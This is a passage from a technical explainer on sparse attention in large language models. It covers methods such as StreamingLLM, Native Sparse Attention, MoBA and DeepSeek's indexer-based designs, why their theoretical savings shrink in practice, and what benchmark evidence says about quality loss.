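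Throughput improved by less, with an average gain over the single chain of 3 to 5 per cent with five checked tokens and 8 to 9 per cent with six. With more checked tokens, the gain levelled off at around 10 per cent, although the number of accepted tokens kept rising, because managing the extra branches took up the time they saved. The gain also depended on batch size. With six checked tokens, it was about 8 per cent for a single request, 11 per cent for four and 7 per cent for 64. The best result, 18.5 per cent, came from open-ended chat at a batch size of four. Liu and Li expect the bookkeeping to remain necessary, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still compresses its cache in this way despite its revised attention design.

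## How does sparse attention choose which tokens to read?

In ordinary, or dense, attention, every token reads the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Sparse attention saves work by having each token read only some of them. The difficulty is picking the right ones without doing as much work as reading them all.

### What dense attention costs

In prefill, the computation for dense attention grows with the square of the input length. Each token is compared with the tokens before it, so a prompt of L tokens requires about L²/2 comparisons in each head of each layer. The 8,000-token contract requires 32 million. A bundle of sixteen such contracts, or 128,000 tokens, requires 8.2 billion, which is 256 times as many, while the computation in the feed-forward networks grows only sixteenfold.

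A decode step handles one new token, so the work it involves grows in proportion to the length of the context. DeepSeek-V3 reads 0.56 gigabytes of cache per step after one contract and 9 gigabytes after sixteen. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that attention takes 70 to 80 per cent of decoding time with 64,000 tokens of context.

Much of this reading contributes little to the result. After softmax, a token that scores 5 points below the best one gets 0.7 per cent of the best one's weight. But a thousand such tokens together get almost seven times as much weight as the best one. Yuan and colleagues cite a measurement in which the top 20 per cent of tokens received only 70 per cent of the attention, so the rest may still matter.

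### Deleting tokens and skipping them

The simplest way to choose tokens is by position. With a sliding window, each token reads only the most recent ones, say the last 1,024, so decode steps stop getting slower as the text grows. But on models trained with dense attention, the output collapsed as soon as the first few tokens of the text dropped out of the window.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to softmax. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, so even when nothing in the text matches a query, the weight must go somewhere. In training it ends up on the first tokens, which all later tokens can read. Removing those tokens changes every other weight. The paper's remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens along with the window.

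They tested this on a 65,000-token book with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, measuring perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of the text get worse. At a perplexity of 5, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

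StreamingLLM ran stably on texts of up to 4 million tokens, but it deletes everything between the opening tokens and the window. If a user asks about a clause of the contract that has left the window, the model can't look it up. H2O, also from 2023, adapts its deletions to the text, but it can't recover a token it has deleted either.

Deletion frees memory as well as saving reading time, but an engine can't predict which tokens will matter later. A sentence about notice periods may be irrelevant while the model summarises the rent and essential two paragraphs later. Quest, a method from 2024, therefore keeps the whole cache and chooses which parts to read for each query. It divides the cache into blocks and records the smallest and largest value of each key coordinate in each block. Multiplying these values by the query gives a rough estimate of how well the block could match, and the model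 reads only the blocks with the highest estimates. Skipped tokens stay available for later queries, but the cache takes up as much memory as before.

Yuan and colleagues compared these methods on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, with each query reading 2,560 tokens. H2O averaged 0.303 and Quest 0.392, against 0.437 for dense attention. They also tried an ideal selector, which computed every attention score and kept the highest. It saves no time, but its score of 0.423 shows what Quest could reach with perfect choices. By that measure, about two-thirds of Quest's shortfall came from picking the wrong tokens. The rest presumably arose because the model was trained with access to all the tokens. The team was promoting its own design, so the exact gaps deserve some caution.

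### Training with blocks

That design, Native Sparse Attention, is sparse from the start of training, so the model can adapt to it. Each query reads three things:

- **Summaries.** A small network turns each stretch of 32 tokens into one key and one value, with a new stretch starting every 16 tokens.
- **Selected blocks.** The query reads 16 blocks of 64 tokens in full. These always include the first block and the two most recent ones.
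- **A window.** The query also reads the latest 512 tokens.

The layer runs attention on each of these separately and mixes the results in proportions that the model learns. It also ranks blocks by the attention their summaries receive, to choose which ones the query reads in full. Because the summaries contribute directly to the output, ordinary training improves them, which in turn improves the choice of blocks.

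With 65,536 tokens of context, a query reads 4,096 summaries, 1,024 tokens from the selected blocks and 512 from the window. That is 5,632 entries in total, and dense attention would read 11.6 times as many. Yuan and colleagues selected blocks instead of single tokens because GPUs read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data, and because neighbouring tokens tend to receive similar amounts of attention.

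They trained two 27-billion-parameter models on 270 billion tokens each, one with this design and one with dense attention. The sparse model averaged 0.469 on LongBench and 0.456 on general tests, while the dense model averaged 0.437 and 0.443. They suggest that the sparse model may have scored higher because reading fewer tokens filters out noise. Because the comparison covers only two small models, it is stronger evidence that sparse attention does little harm than that it improves results.

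*MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, describes a simpler block method. Most of the researchers worked at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. MoBA averages the keys in each block, multiplies the average by the query and reads the blocks with the highest results, always including the one containing the current token. This adds no parameters, so a layer can switch between MoBA and dense attention during training.

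The MoBA paper compares five pairs of models with 568 million to 2.1 billion parameters, each pair made up of a MoBA model and a dense one. The MoBA models read at most three blocks of 512 tokens, which is 19 per cent of an 8,192-token text. Their prediction error on texts of that length stayed within 0.001 of the dense models'. On texts of 32,768 tokens, where three blocks make up only 5 per cent, MoBA did slightly worse on the final tokens at all five sizes, though the gap narrowed as the models grew.

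Averaging can hide a single important token in a large block. Suppose one token in a block of 512 scores 10 against the query and the others score zero. The block averages 0.02 and ranks below a block in which every token scores 0.1. In a block of 64, the same token would bring the average to 0.16, and the block would rank above the other one. *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (Xiao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a statistical model and recommends smaller blocks. Small blocks run inefficiently on GPUs, so the paper also introduces a special kernel for them. MiniMax-M3, a 2026 model, scores each block by its highest-scoring token instead of its average.

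### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek took the blocks down to single tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company added to a model that it had already trained with dense attention. Every layer gets an indexer, a small component that scores the earlier tokens so that the main attention can read only the best-scoring ones. The score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

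> I(t,s) = Σ_j w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s))

The indexer has several heads, numbered by j. For each head, it computes a query q(t,j) and a weight w(t,j) from the current token t. It also computes a single key k(s) from each earlier token s, which all the heads share. To measure how well a query matches a key, the indexer multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. ReLU replaces negative matches with zero. The indexer then multiplies each head's match by that head's weight and adds up the results to get the earlier token's score. The layer attends only to the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is a fixed number, not the key k(s).

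As an example, take five earlier tokens, two heads with weights of 1 and 0.5, and k = 2.

| Earlier token | Match in head 1 | Match in head 2 | Index score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 | Yes |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 | Yes |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 | No |

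The main attention now reads only tokens 3 and 1. Suppose dense attention would have given the five tokens 20, 4, 60, 2 and 14 per cent of the weight. Softmax over these two gives 25 per cent to token 1 and 75 per cent to token 3, and the output lacks the other three tokens' contributions.

DeepSeek chose ReLU because it is fast to compute, but it also affects which tokens the model selects. Without ReLU, the −3 in head 2 would lower token 1's score to 1.5, and the model would select token 5 instead. ReLU therefore means that a high score in one head can be enough for a token to be selected.

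In DeepSeek-V3.2, k is 2,048 and the context holds up to 131,072 tokens (128K). With a full context, the main attention reads about 1.6 per cent of the tokens. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, it reads 0.14 gigabytes per step instead of 9.2. The saving is much smaller for the 8,000-token contract, where 2,048 tokens are about a quarter of the total, and there is none for prompts shorter than 2,048 tokens. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, and *IndexCache* (2026) notes that this takes up a significant part of the attention computation with long contexts.

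As with Quest, the engine keeps the whole cache and makes a new selection from it for each token at each layer. The cache gets slightly bigger because the engine must also store the indexer's keys.

Selecting single tokens means reading from scattered places in memory. Yuan and colleagues, several of them from DeepSeek, had argued against this earlier that year. DeepSeek-V3.2 partly compensates by having all the attention heads in a layer share one selection and one compressed entry per token, so every head uses each entry the chip fetches.

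### Training the indexer

Training adjusts each of a model's weights in whichever direction improves its predictions. This doesn't work for the indexer, because a tiny change to an index score normally leaves the same 2,048 tokens selected, so the predictions don't change. *HyScale* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the indexer therefore needs a separate loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce).

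DeepSeek trains the indexer to imitate the main attention. For each query, it adds up the attention that every earlier token receives across all the heads and scales the totals so that they sum to one. This gives each token a target share, p(s). Softmax turns the index scores into shares as well, r(s). The loss measures how far apart the two sets of shares are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

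> Loss = Σ_s p(s) · ln(p(s) ÷ r(s))

In the example, the targets are 20, 4, 60, 2 and 14 per cent, and the index scores convert to 15, 1, 69, 6 and 9 per cent. The loss is 0.057, and it would be zero if the two sets of percentages matched. Training would raise the scores of tokens 1, 2 and 5 and lower those of tokens 3 and 4.

DeepSeek trained the indexer in two stages. It first kept dense attention and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. Starting with sparse attention would have meant using an untrained indexer to choose tokens. DeepSeek then switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model, including the indexer, for another 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens, so that the main model could adapt to reading only the selected tokens. In this stage the indexer's loss covers only the 2,048 selected tokens, since the main attention no longer computes weights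 for the others.

DeepSeek trains the indexer and the main model at the same time, but the indexer learns only from the imitation loss and the main model only from predicting text. The indexer takes its input from the main model, so its loss would normally send gradients (the values that determine which way training moves each weight) back into that model. DeepSeek blocks these gradients.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives no reason for separating the gradients beyond separate optimisation. Without the separation, the main model could reduce the imitation loss by making its attention easier to imitate, even if its predictions got worse. Yuan and colleagues had earlier tried an imitation loss for selecting blocks in a 3-billion-parameter model, and the model predicted text less well than with Native Sparse Attention. They wrote that such losses often make models worse. The imitation loss may have worked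 in DeepSeek-V3.2 because the gradients were separated, or because training started from a model that already had good attention for the indexer to copy.

DeepSeek compared the first sparse version, V3.2-Exp, with V3.1-Terminus, the dense model it came from, and found no substantial loss of quality on short or long tasks. Outside tests support this finding. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and the two models had nearly equal ratings on ChatbotArena, where users vote between anonymous answers. However, V3.2-Exp was also trained on over 900 billion more tokens, which could have hidden a small loss from sparse attention.

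### Compressing before selecting

DeepSeek-V3.2 reads few tokens but still stores them all. The next generation also stores less, and most of its layers alternate between two kinds of attention (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one entry, and an indexer then selects entries using the same formula as before. The larger model, V4-Pro, keeps the best 1,024 entries, and the smaller V4-Flash keeps 512. Each entry is a weighted average whose weights depend on the text, so the model can learn to give an important number more weight than the word "the". The average covers eight tokens, the four the entry represents and the four before them, which makes the boundaries between groups less abrupt.

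Heavily compressed attention merges 128 tokens into each entry. This leaves so few entries that the layer can read them all without an indexer. The table compares the layers at one million tokens.

| Type of layer | Entries in the cache | Entries each query reads |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,000,000 | 2,048 |
| V4-Pro, compressed sparse | 250,000 | 1,024 |
| V4-Pro, heavily compressed | about 7,800 | about 7,800 |

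The two kinds of layer compensate for each other's weaknesses. A compressed sparse layer reads in fairly fine detail but can miss a passage if the indexer gives it a low score. A heavily compressed layer reads every passage, but only in coarse detail. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, V4-Flash has 21 compressed sparse layers and 20 heavily compressed ones. Its first two layers use only a sliding window.

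Both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Recent tokens usually matter most, and a query can't read a compressed entry until its group is complete, so it would otherwise miss the tokens just before it. V4 also has a built-in fix for the problem that StreamingLLM addressed. Each head adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, so the attention weights can sum to less than one and don't have to go to an irrelevant token when nothing matches.

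DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much calculation per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10 per cent as much KV cache. It needs less calculation even though it has more active parameters (49 billion against 37 billion). For V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, the estimates are 10 per cent for calculation and 7 per cent for KV cache.

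The table explains much of this. Averaged over the two kinds of layer, V4-Pro stores about 13 per cent as many entries as DeepSeek-V3.2, which accounts for most of the reduction in the cache. The main attention doesn't do much less work, and a heavily compressed layer reads more entries than a DeepSeek-V3.2 layer. But the indexer has a quarter as many entries to score and runs in only half the layers, so it does about an eighth of the scoring. These are counts of calculations and bytes, which don't translate directly into seconds.

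Once four tokens have been compressed into one entry and have left the window, later queries can't read any of them individually, as they could in DeepSeek-V3.2. The long-document scores show no obvious damage. On LongBench-V2, the untuned version of DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and it had also changed the training data and much else about the models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the attention design.

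### Sharing caches between layers

In September 2026 DeepSeek revised the design again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model that drops heavy compression and compresses less elsewhere. In the first half of the model, two layers use only a sliding window and the rest merge just two tokens into each entry, while the second half doesn't merge tokens at all. The model saves memory by sharing caches between layers instead.

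Only four of the 38 layers with long-range attention store their own cache. Another four reuse an earlier layer's cache but select their own entries from it, searching a shortlist of at most 16,384 entries instead of the whole context. The other 30 reuse both the cache and the selection. Each layer still has its own 128-token window and computes its own queries, so two layers can extract different information from the same 512 entries.

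DeepSeek gives the size of the shared cache as 890 bytes per token, and this figure follows from the published design. Each entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits each (256 bytes) and 32 bytes of scales. The indexer's key adds 68 bytes, for a total of 356. Three of the four caches hold one entry for every two tokens and the fourth holds one for each token, which makes 2.5 entries, or 890 bytes, per token. A conversation of a million tokens therefore needs 0.89 gigabytes, compared with 70 gigabytes at DeepSeek-V3's rate.

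DeepSeek also changed how it introduces sparsity in training. V4-Flash used dense attention for its first trillion tokens and then briefly warmed up the indexer, much as DeepSeek-V3.2 had. V4.1-Flash used sparse attention from the first step, on sequences of 64K tokens. By DeepSeek's count, which gives less weight to low-precision arithmetic, lengthening the context from 4K tokens to a million increases the computation per new token by only a quarter.

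## Why do savings on paper often fail to appear in practice?

With sparse attention, the main attention reads far fewer tokens, but requests don't get faster in proportion. The indexer still scores every token, the rest of the model takes as long as before, and chips read scattered tokens much less efficiently than adjacent ones. A model may also lose abilities that its developer's tests don't cover.

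### The indexer becomes the bottleneck

NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026) compares a dense-attention layer of DeepSeek-R1 with a sparse-attention layer of DeepSeek-V3.2 during prefill of a 128K-token prompt. Attention takes 91 per cent of the time in the dense layer. In the sparse layer, the main attention takes 24 per cent, but the indexer and the top-k selection take 47 per cent.

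These percentages give a rough estimate of the speed-up, assuming that everything outside attention takes equally long in both models. That work makes up 9 per cent of the dense layer's time and 29 per cent of the sparse layer's, so the sparse layer is about 3.2 times as fast. The main attention alone is about 12 times as fast. On average, a token in that prompt has about 65,000 tokens before it and attends to 2,048 of them, or one in 32, so the saving in time is much smaller than the saving in tokens read.

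Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LongCat Sparse Attention* that the indexer typically has half as many heads as the main attention and keys about a third as long, so comparing a query with one token takes about a sixth as much arithmetic. But with 1,024K tokens of context, the indexer makes 512 times as many comparisons as the main attention. The team, at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that trains the LongCat models, timed the indexer and the main attention in one layer during decode, with four requests in the batch.

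| Context (tokens) | Indexer (ms) | Main attention (ms) | Indexer's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.034 | 0.097 | 26% |
| 64K | 0.078 | 0.097 | 45% |
| 128K | 0.154 | 0.100 | 61% |
| 256K | 0.302 | 0.102 | 75% |
| 1,024K | 0.930 | 0.102 | 90% |

In *AttentionIndex*, Park and Hwu (2026) of NVIDIA timed a whole prefill of one million tokens, including the feed-forward networks. Scoring and top-k selection took 53 per cent of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58 per cent on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Both models already reduce this work, V4-Flash by merging every four tokens before scoring them and GLM-5.3 by sharing selections between layers. On GLM-5.3, picking out the 2,048 highest scores took nearly twice as long as the main attention. Faster scoring would therefore not be enough, and engineers also need to shorten the list of scores.

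The share of prefill time that selection takes limits how much any remedy can help. If selection takes 58 per cent of the time, removing it completely would make prefill 2.4 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.42). For V4-Flash, the limit is 2.1 times.

### Running fewer indexers, or hiding them

One way to save is to run the indexer in fewer layers. *IndexCache*, from Tsinghua University and Z.ai, found that neighbouring layers of a 30-billion-parameter model shared 70 to 100 per cent of their selected tokens. The method keeps the indexer in one layer out of four, for example, and the layers in between reuse the latest selection. With a 200K-token context, this reduced prefill time from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds and raised the decode speed for a single request from 58 to 86 tokens per second. With 10K tokens, both gains were only about 25 per cent.

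However, most layers now read tokens chosen for a different layer, and this harms some layers much more than others. For a finished model, the researchers therefore remove the indexers one at a time, each time picking the one whose removal raises the prediction error least. A developer who can still train the model can instead teach each remaining indexer to imitate the attention of all the layers it serves. If one layer gives a token 10 per cent of its attention and another gives it 30 per cent, the indexer's target is 20 per cent. The indexer's shares r(s) affect the imitation loss only through the terms −p(s) · ln r(s), which are proportional to the targets p(s), so averaging the losses of several layers has the same effect on training as averaging their targets.

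*Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside test, as it comes from Writer, a company that didn't develop any of the models involved. It reports less overlap between neighbouring layers on larger models. Its overlap measure works out at about 59 per cent of the selected tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 41 per cent for GLM-5.

The speed-ups were smaller too. Keeping a quarter of the indexers made decode 19 to 23 per cent faster on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 14 to 18 per cent faster on GLM-5. Even removing nearly all of them made DeepSeek-V3.2 only 31 per cent faster, so the indexers had taken up about a quarter of each decode step. *IndexCache* gives the speed-up for GLM-5 as about 1.2 times in one place and at least 1.3 times in another. Dilbaz and colleagues measured a decode speed-up of only 1.08 to 1.11 times with half the indexers removed, although prefill may gain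 more.

At these settings, scores on long-document tests stayed within about three points of the original. But when GLM-5 kept only one indexer in sixteen, it could no longer find any of the numbers testers had hidden in long texts. Retraining the indexers, which hold about 0.5 per cent of the model's parameters, restored a perfect score.

Dilbaz and colleagues propose running the indexer in parallel with attention instead of removing it. Normally, a layer's attention has to wait for its own indexer to finish. In their scheme, the layer attends to the tokens that the previous indexer selected while its own indexer selects tokens for a later layer. This alone made decode 20 to 26 per cent faster on DeepSeek-V3.2. Combined with IndexCache at half the indexers, it was up to 14.5 per cent faster than IndexCache alone. The selections are slightly out of date, but on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context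 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost about two points and GLM-5 gained about two, changes small enough to be noise.

The gain disappeared when 64 requests ran at once. The hidden indexer relies on memory bandwidth that the attention and feed-forward steps would otherwise leave idle, and the researchers think these steps use all of it when the batch is large. Speculative decoding has a similar weakness. But long contexts keep batches small. With 128K tokens per request, the eight-GPU test machine had room for only six requests.

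### Searching only part of the text

The remaining indexers can also avoid scoring every token. *HISA* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and averages the indexer's keys within each block. The indexer scores these averages, keeps the best 64 blocks and then scores each of the 8,192 tokens in them. It still selects 2,048 single tokens, so the method works on a finished model without retraining. Xu and colleagues, whose contact addresses are at Peking University and the social media company Xiaohongshu, tested it on models from other developers.

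With 64K tokens of context, the indexer computes 8,704 scores instead of 65,536, or 7.5 times fewer, but on an A100 it became only up to 3.75 times as fast. With 128K tokens, there are 14 times fewer scores, but when the team served DeepSeek-V3.2 on eight H200 GPUs, throughput rose only 1.65 times and the time to the first token fell from 106 to 63 seconds. Part of the shortfall may disappear with better kernels, because the team compared its own less polished ones with DeepSeek's hand-tuned ones.

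The method lowers selection recall, the share of the tokens chosen by an exhaustive search that the faster search also finds. Park and Hwu measured this on GLM-5.3, with HiSA keeping about 8,000 candidate tokens. On documents from LongBench-v2, recall fell from 83.9 per cent with 16K tokens of context to 41.8 per cent with 256K. The candidates made up half the text at 16K and a thirty-second of it at 256K, so HiSA did much better than random blocks, which would have given about 50 and 3 per cent. As in MoBA, averaging over a block can hide a single important token.

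Park and Hwu's AttentionIndex method groups tokens by the similarity of their index keys instead of their position. If a contract mentions notice periods on pages 2, 9 and 30, those tokens can end up in one group, and a query about notice periods has a good chance of finding them together. Database engineers have long used this technique, called an inverted-file index, to search large collections. They can usually build the index once, but a model's text grows with every token, and no token may use an index that contains information about later ones.

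On GLM-5.3, the search can use new tokens immediately. The system sorts new tokens into eight groups after every 1,024 tokens and regroups the whole text after every 16,384, reusing most of the previous grouping to save time. A small network also adjusts each group's representative key so that it better predicts which groups contain the tokens the indexer would choose.

The table compares the methods at settings with similar speed. The speed and recall figures are for one million tokens, while the RULER tests used 128K to 512K.

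| Model and method | Prefill speed (exhaustive = 1) | Recall | RULER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, exhaustive | 1.0 | 100% | 81.8% |
| GLM-5.3, HiSA | 1.9 | 69.6% | 62.6% |
| GLM-5.3, AttentionIndex | 1.8 | 86.6% | 73.6% |
| V4-Flash, exhaustive | 1.0 | 100% | 77.8% |
| V4-Flash, HiSA | 1.6 | 76.5% | 67.3% |
| V4-Flash, AttentionIndex | 1.6 | 86.5% | 74.9% |

With one million tokens of context, AttentionIndex made prefill 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as exhaustive selection, depending on the model and on how many candidates it kept. But on GLM-5.3, choosing and maintaining the index's groups took 15 per cent of the GPU's work, more than the 11 per cent that went into scoring and top-k selection. With 256K tokens, the index didn't always save more time than it used. HiSA also remained faster than AttentionIndex in decode. When a long prompt arrived while the machine was writing other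 answers, HiSA produced those answers 1.54 to 1.65 times as fast as exhaustive selection, compared with 1.40 to 1.45 times for AttentionIndex.

The effect of the missing tokens depends heavily on the test. On GLM-5.3, the HiSA setting in the table lowered the score by 19.2 points on RULER but only 2.8 on LongBench-v2. Park and Hwu suggest that LongBench-v2 depends more on reasoning, so a model can fail its questions even when it has the right tokens. A developer who tested only on LongBench-v2 could conclude that searching by block barely reduces accuracy. Xu and colleagues reported results close to the original on LongBench and on a test of finding one hidden fact. Park and Hwu were comparing HiSA with their own method, but their results show how such a conclusion could fail for longer texts and harder searches.

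### Building the savings into the model

Developers who train their own models can let the model adapt to a search that takes less compute. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Qwen Sparse Attention merges the index keys of neighbouring tokens before scoring, so the indexer has fewer keys to process.

LongCat Sparse Attention combines several remedies. Neighbouring layers share a selection, and the shared indexer is trained to serve them all. Zan and colleagues found that quality held up when two layers shared an indexer, a more cautious setting than IndexCache's four. At inference, the indexer searches in two stages, much as in HiSA. The team added this without retraining and reports a marginal loss of quality. LongCat also reserves part of each query's token budget for the first tokens of the text and the most recent ones, mainly because chips read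 neighbouring tokens faster than scattered ones.

Most layers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reuse the caches and selections of other layers. The model takes its shortlist of 16,384 entries from a search it has to do anyway. The first layer in the second half of the model scores every entry, gives each block of eight entries the highest score in the block, and shortlists the best 2,048 blocks. The later indexers search only this shortlist. Because the layer uses the highest score instead of the average, one important entry is enough to shortlist a block. DeepSeek applied the same restriction during the last phase of training so that the later indexers could learn to work with it.

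The model still has to scan the whole text, but not often. Its four caches together hold 2.5 entries per token of context, so each new token requires about 2.5 scores per earlier token, plus the shortlists. DeepSeek-V3.2 requires 61 scores per earlier token because all 61 of its layers scan the whole text.

When attention takes so little compute, storage becomes a bigger problem. An AI agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and the provider wants to keep the agent's cache between calls instead of processing the whole history again. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, storing and moving these caches is increasingly what limits long tasks. Long-range attention needs only 890 bytes of cache per token, which helps, but each layer also has a cache for its window of 128 recent tokens.

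DeepSeek recomputes the window caches when a conversation resumes instead of keeping them on disk. Reconstructing them exactly would require reprocessing the last 5,120 tokens (128 for each of the 40 layers), because each layer's window depends on the windows of the layers below. DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 tokens and accepts an approximate result, which it says makes a negligible difference to quality. This reduces the stored cache to about an eighth the size of V4-Flash's.

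### Why chips waste part of the saving

The main attention in DeepSeek's design reads few tokens, but it fetches them one at a time, and memory works best when a chip requests a lot of neighbouring data at once. Zan and colleagues at Meituan calculated that fetching single tokens achieves only 4.5 per cent of peak bandwidth on their accelerators. One core can have about 50 reads of 512 bytes under way at the same time, but one token's cache entry takes up 1,152 bytes and needs only three reads, or 6 per cent of that capacity. Only 75 per cent of the 1,536 bytes those reads bring in are useful, which lowers the figure to 4.5 per cent. Meituan doesn't name the accelerators, and the figure may be different on Nvidia's GPUs.

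Reading whole blocks avoids much of this. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind MiniMax-M3, in which each group of 16 query heads selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens. With a million tokens of context, the method reduces the attention calculations by a factor of 28.4. On Nvidia's H800, however, attention ran only 14.2 times as fast in prefill and 7.6 times as fast in decode. The developers attribute the difference to less regular memory access and to the work of scoring and sorting blocks, gathering queries and balancing the load. By their formulas, the indexer, which scores the blocks, accounts for about eight-ninths of the remaining calculations.

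It is also hard to keep the matrix units busy. These units multiply whole tiles of numbers, in this case 128 rows by 128 columns. One token supplies a row for each of the 16 heads that share its selection, so it would fill only an eighth of the tile. Other tokens' queries can't normally fill the rest, because those tokens have selected different blocks.

MiniMax's kernel solves this by going through the text block by block. For each block, it collects the queries that selected it and packs eight tokens' queries into one tile. This also raises the number of calculations per byte of memory traffic from about 16 to about 85. But the kernel has to save partial results for each query and combine them later. It must also split up the work on blocks that many queries select, since nearly every query selects the first one. In decode, a request has only one new token at a time, so there are no other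 tokens' queries to pack with it, which may be one reason for the smaller speed-up.

NVIDIA gives designers similar advice, based on experiments with a production kernel for its own GPUs. One of the main guidelines, listed in an AI-generated summary at the top of its post, is that the indexer's queries should fit into a tile of about 200 rows. The number of rows is the number of heads that share a key multiplied by the number of tokens the model checks at once. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 64 index heads that share one key. If one GPU handles them all, checking two drafted tokens along with the next one takes 192 rows, which just fit. A third drafted token raises the total to 256, which is too many. An engineer who lengthens the draft in speculative decoding can therefore make the indexer less efficient without changing the indexer itself.

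Another guideline is to fuse the top-k selection with the scoring kernel. If the two are separate, the first kernel writes every score to memory and the second reads them back. Processing 8,192 tokens of a prompt against a million earlier ones produces 8.6 billion scores per layer, or 17 gigabytes at two bytes each. A fused kernel can discard low scores immediately, much as FlashAttention discards its table of attention scores. During decoding, consecutive tokens tend to select similar entries, so using the previous token's selection as a first guess makes top-k 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast.

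Large blocks also suit NVIDIA chips, which can fetch them in bulk and use them for several queries. But a large block includes many tokens that the query doesn't need, and these take up space that others could have filled. DeepSeek accepts slower reads to get finer selection, while MiniMax accepts coarser selection to get faster reads.

### Does the model get worse?

In October 2025, MiniMax went back to dense attention for its M2 model, after using a kind that needs less compute in earlier models. Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Developers publish accounts of their own failed experiments, like this one, less often than accounts of their successes.

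The earlier MiniMax-Text-01 combined dense layers with linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache. On the benchmarks MiniMax used at the time, including MMLU and LongBench, the mixture scored as well as dense attention. At larger scale, however, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several pieces of information. MiniMax devised a test for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match dense attention. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the design had other weaknesses that the test didn't measure. Finding out would have taken a lot of the computation that the design was supposed to save.

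Sun also lists practical obstacles. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than dense attention after a few thousand tokens. To get near that point in practice, MiniMax would have had to make linear attention work with low-precision numbers, prefix caching and speculative decoding, all of which dense attention already supported.

MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2, by continuing to train a dense model with windows in part of its attention. The results got noticeably worse as the context grew. Sun explains that the attention heads that look up distant information form early in training, and later training can hardly change them. The post worried others in the field, including Scholak (2025), who wrote in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that his team was betting heavily on mixed designs and that he had begun to wonder whether the team's assumptions were wrong.

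The experiments Sun describes are weaker evidence against the kind of sparse attention DeepSeek uses. A fixed-size summary permanently loses details, and a sliding window can't reach distant tokens, whereas an indexer leaves every token available for later queries. The warning about benchmarks applies to all three methods.

MiniMax has since changed its mind. Its 428-billion-parameter model, M3, uses MiniMax Sparse Attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Sun co-wrote the paper on the method. To test it, Lai and colleagues trained three versions of a 109-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens each. The first used dense attention throughout. The second used sparse attention from the start, apart from a short warm-up for the indexer. The third used dense attention for 2.6 trillion tokens and sparse attention for most of the rest.

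The model trained sparse from the start scored higher than the dense one on 24 of 30 benchmarks. The converted model scored higher than the dense one on 14 and lower on 15, with one tie. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the dense model scored 76.2, the one trained sparse 77.7 and the converted one 73.7. These results fit Sun's idea that attention patterns form early, though many of the differences are small and there was only one training run of each kind.

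Sun's own objections apply to this comparison too. The 30 benchmarks include MMLU and BBH, two of the benchmarks that had failed to reveal the problem with MiniMax-Text-01. For agent tasks, the paper reports how well the models predicted the text of finished tasks, not whether they could complete the tasks. The tests with 128K tokens compare only the converted model with the dense one. The two scored nearly the same overall (45.9 against 46.5 on the HELMET benchmark and 72.1 against 72.0 on RULER), but the converted model was 2.1 points worse at ranking and using retrieved documents. Lai and colleagues list the remaining gap in long-context retrieval as future work.

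Other developers report similar results. Zan and colleagues found that LongCat Sparse Attention matched dense attention in models of 69 and 560 billion parameters. DeepSeek reports that the untuned V4.1-Flash, trained with sparse attention from the first step, is comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding despite having a third of the parameters. But V4-Pro also uses sparse attention, and DeepSeek improved its training data between the two models, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether dense attention would have been better.

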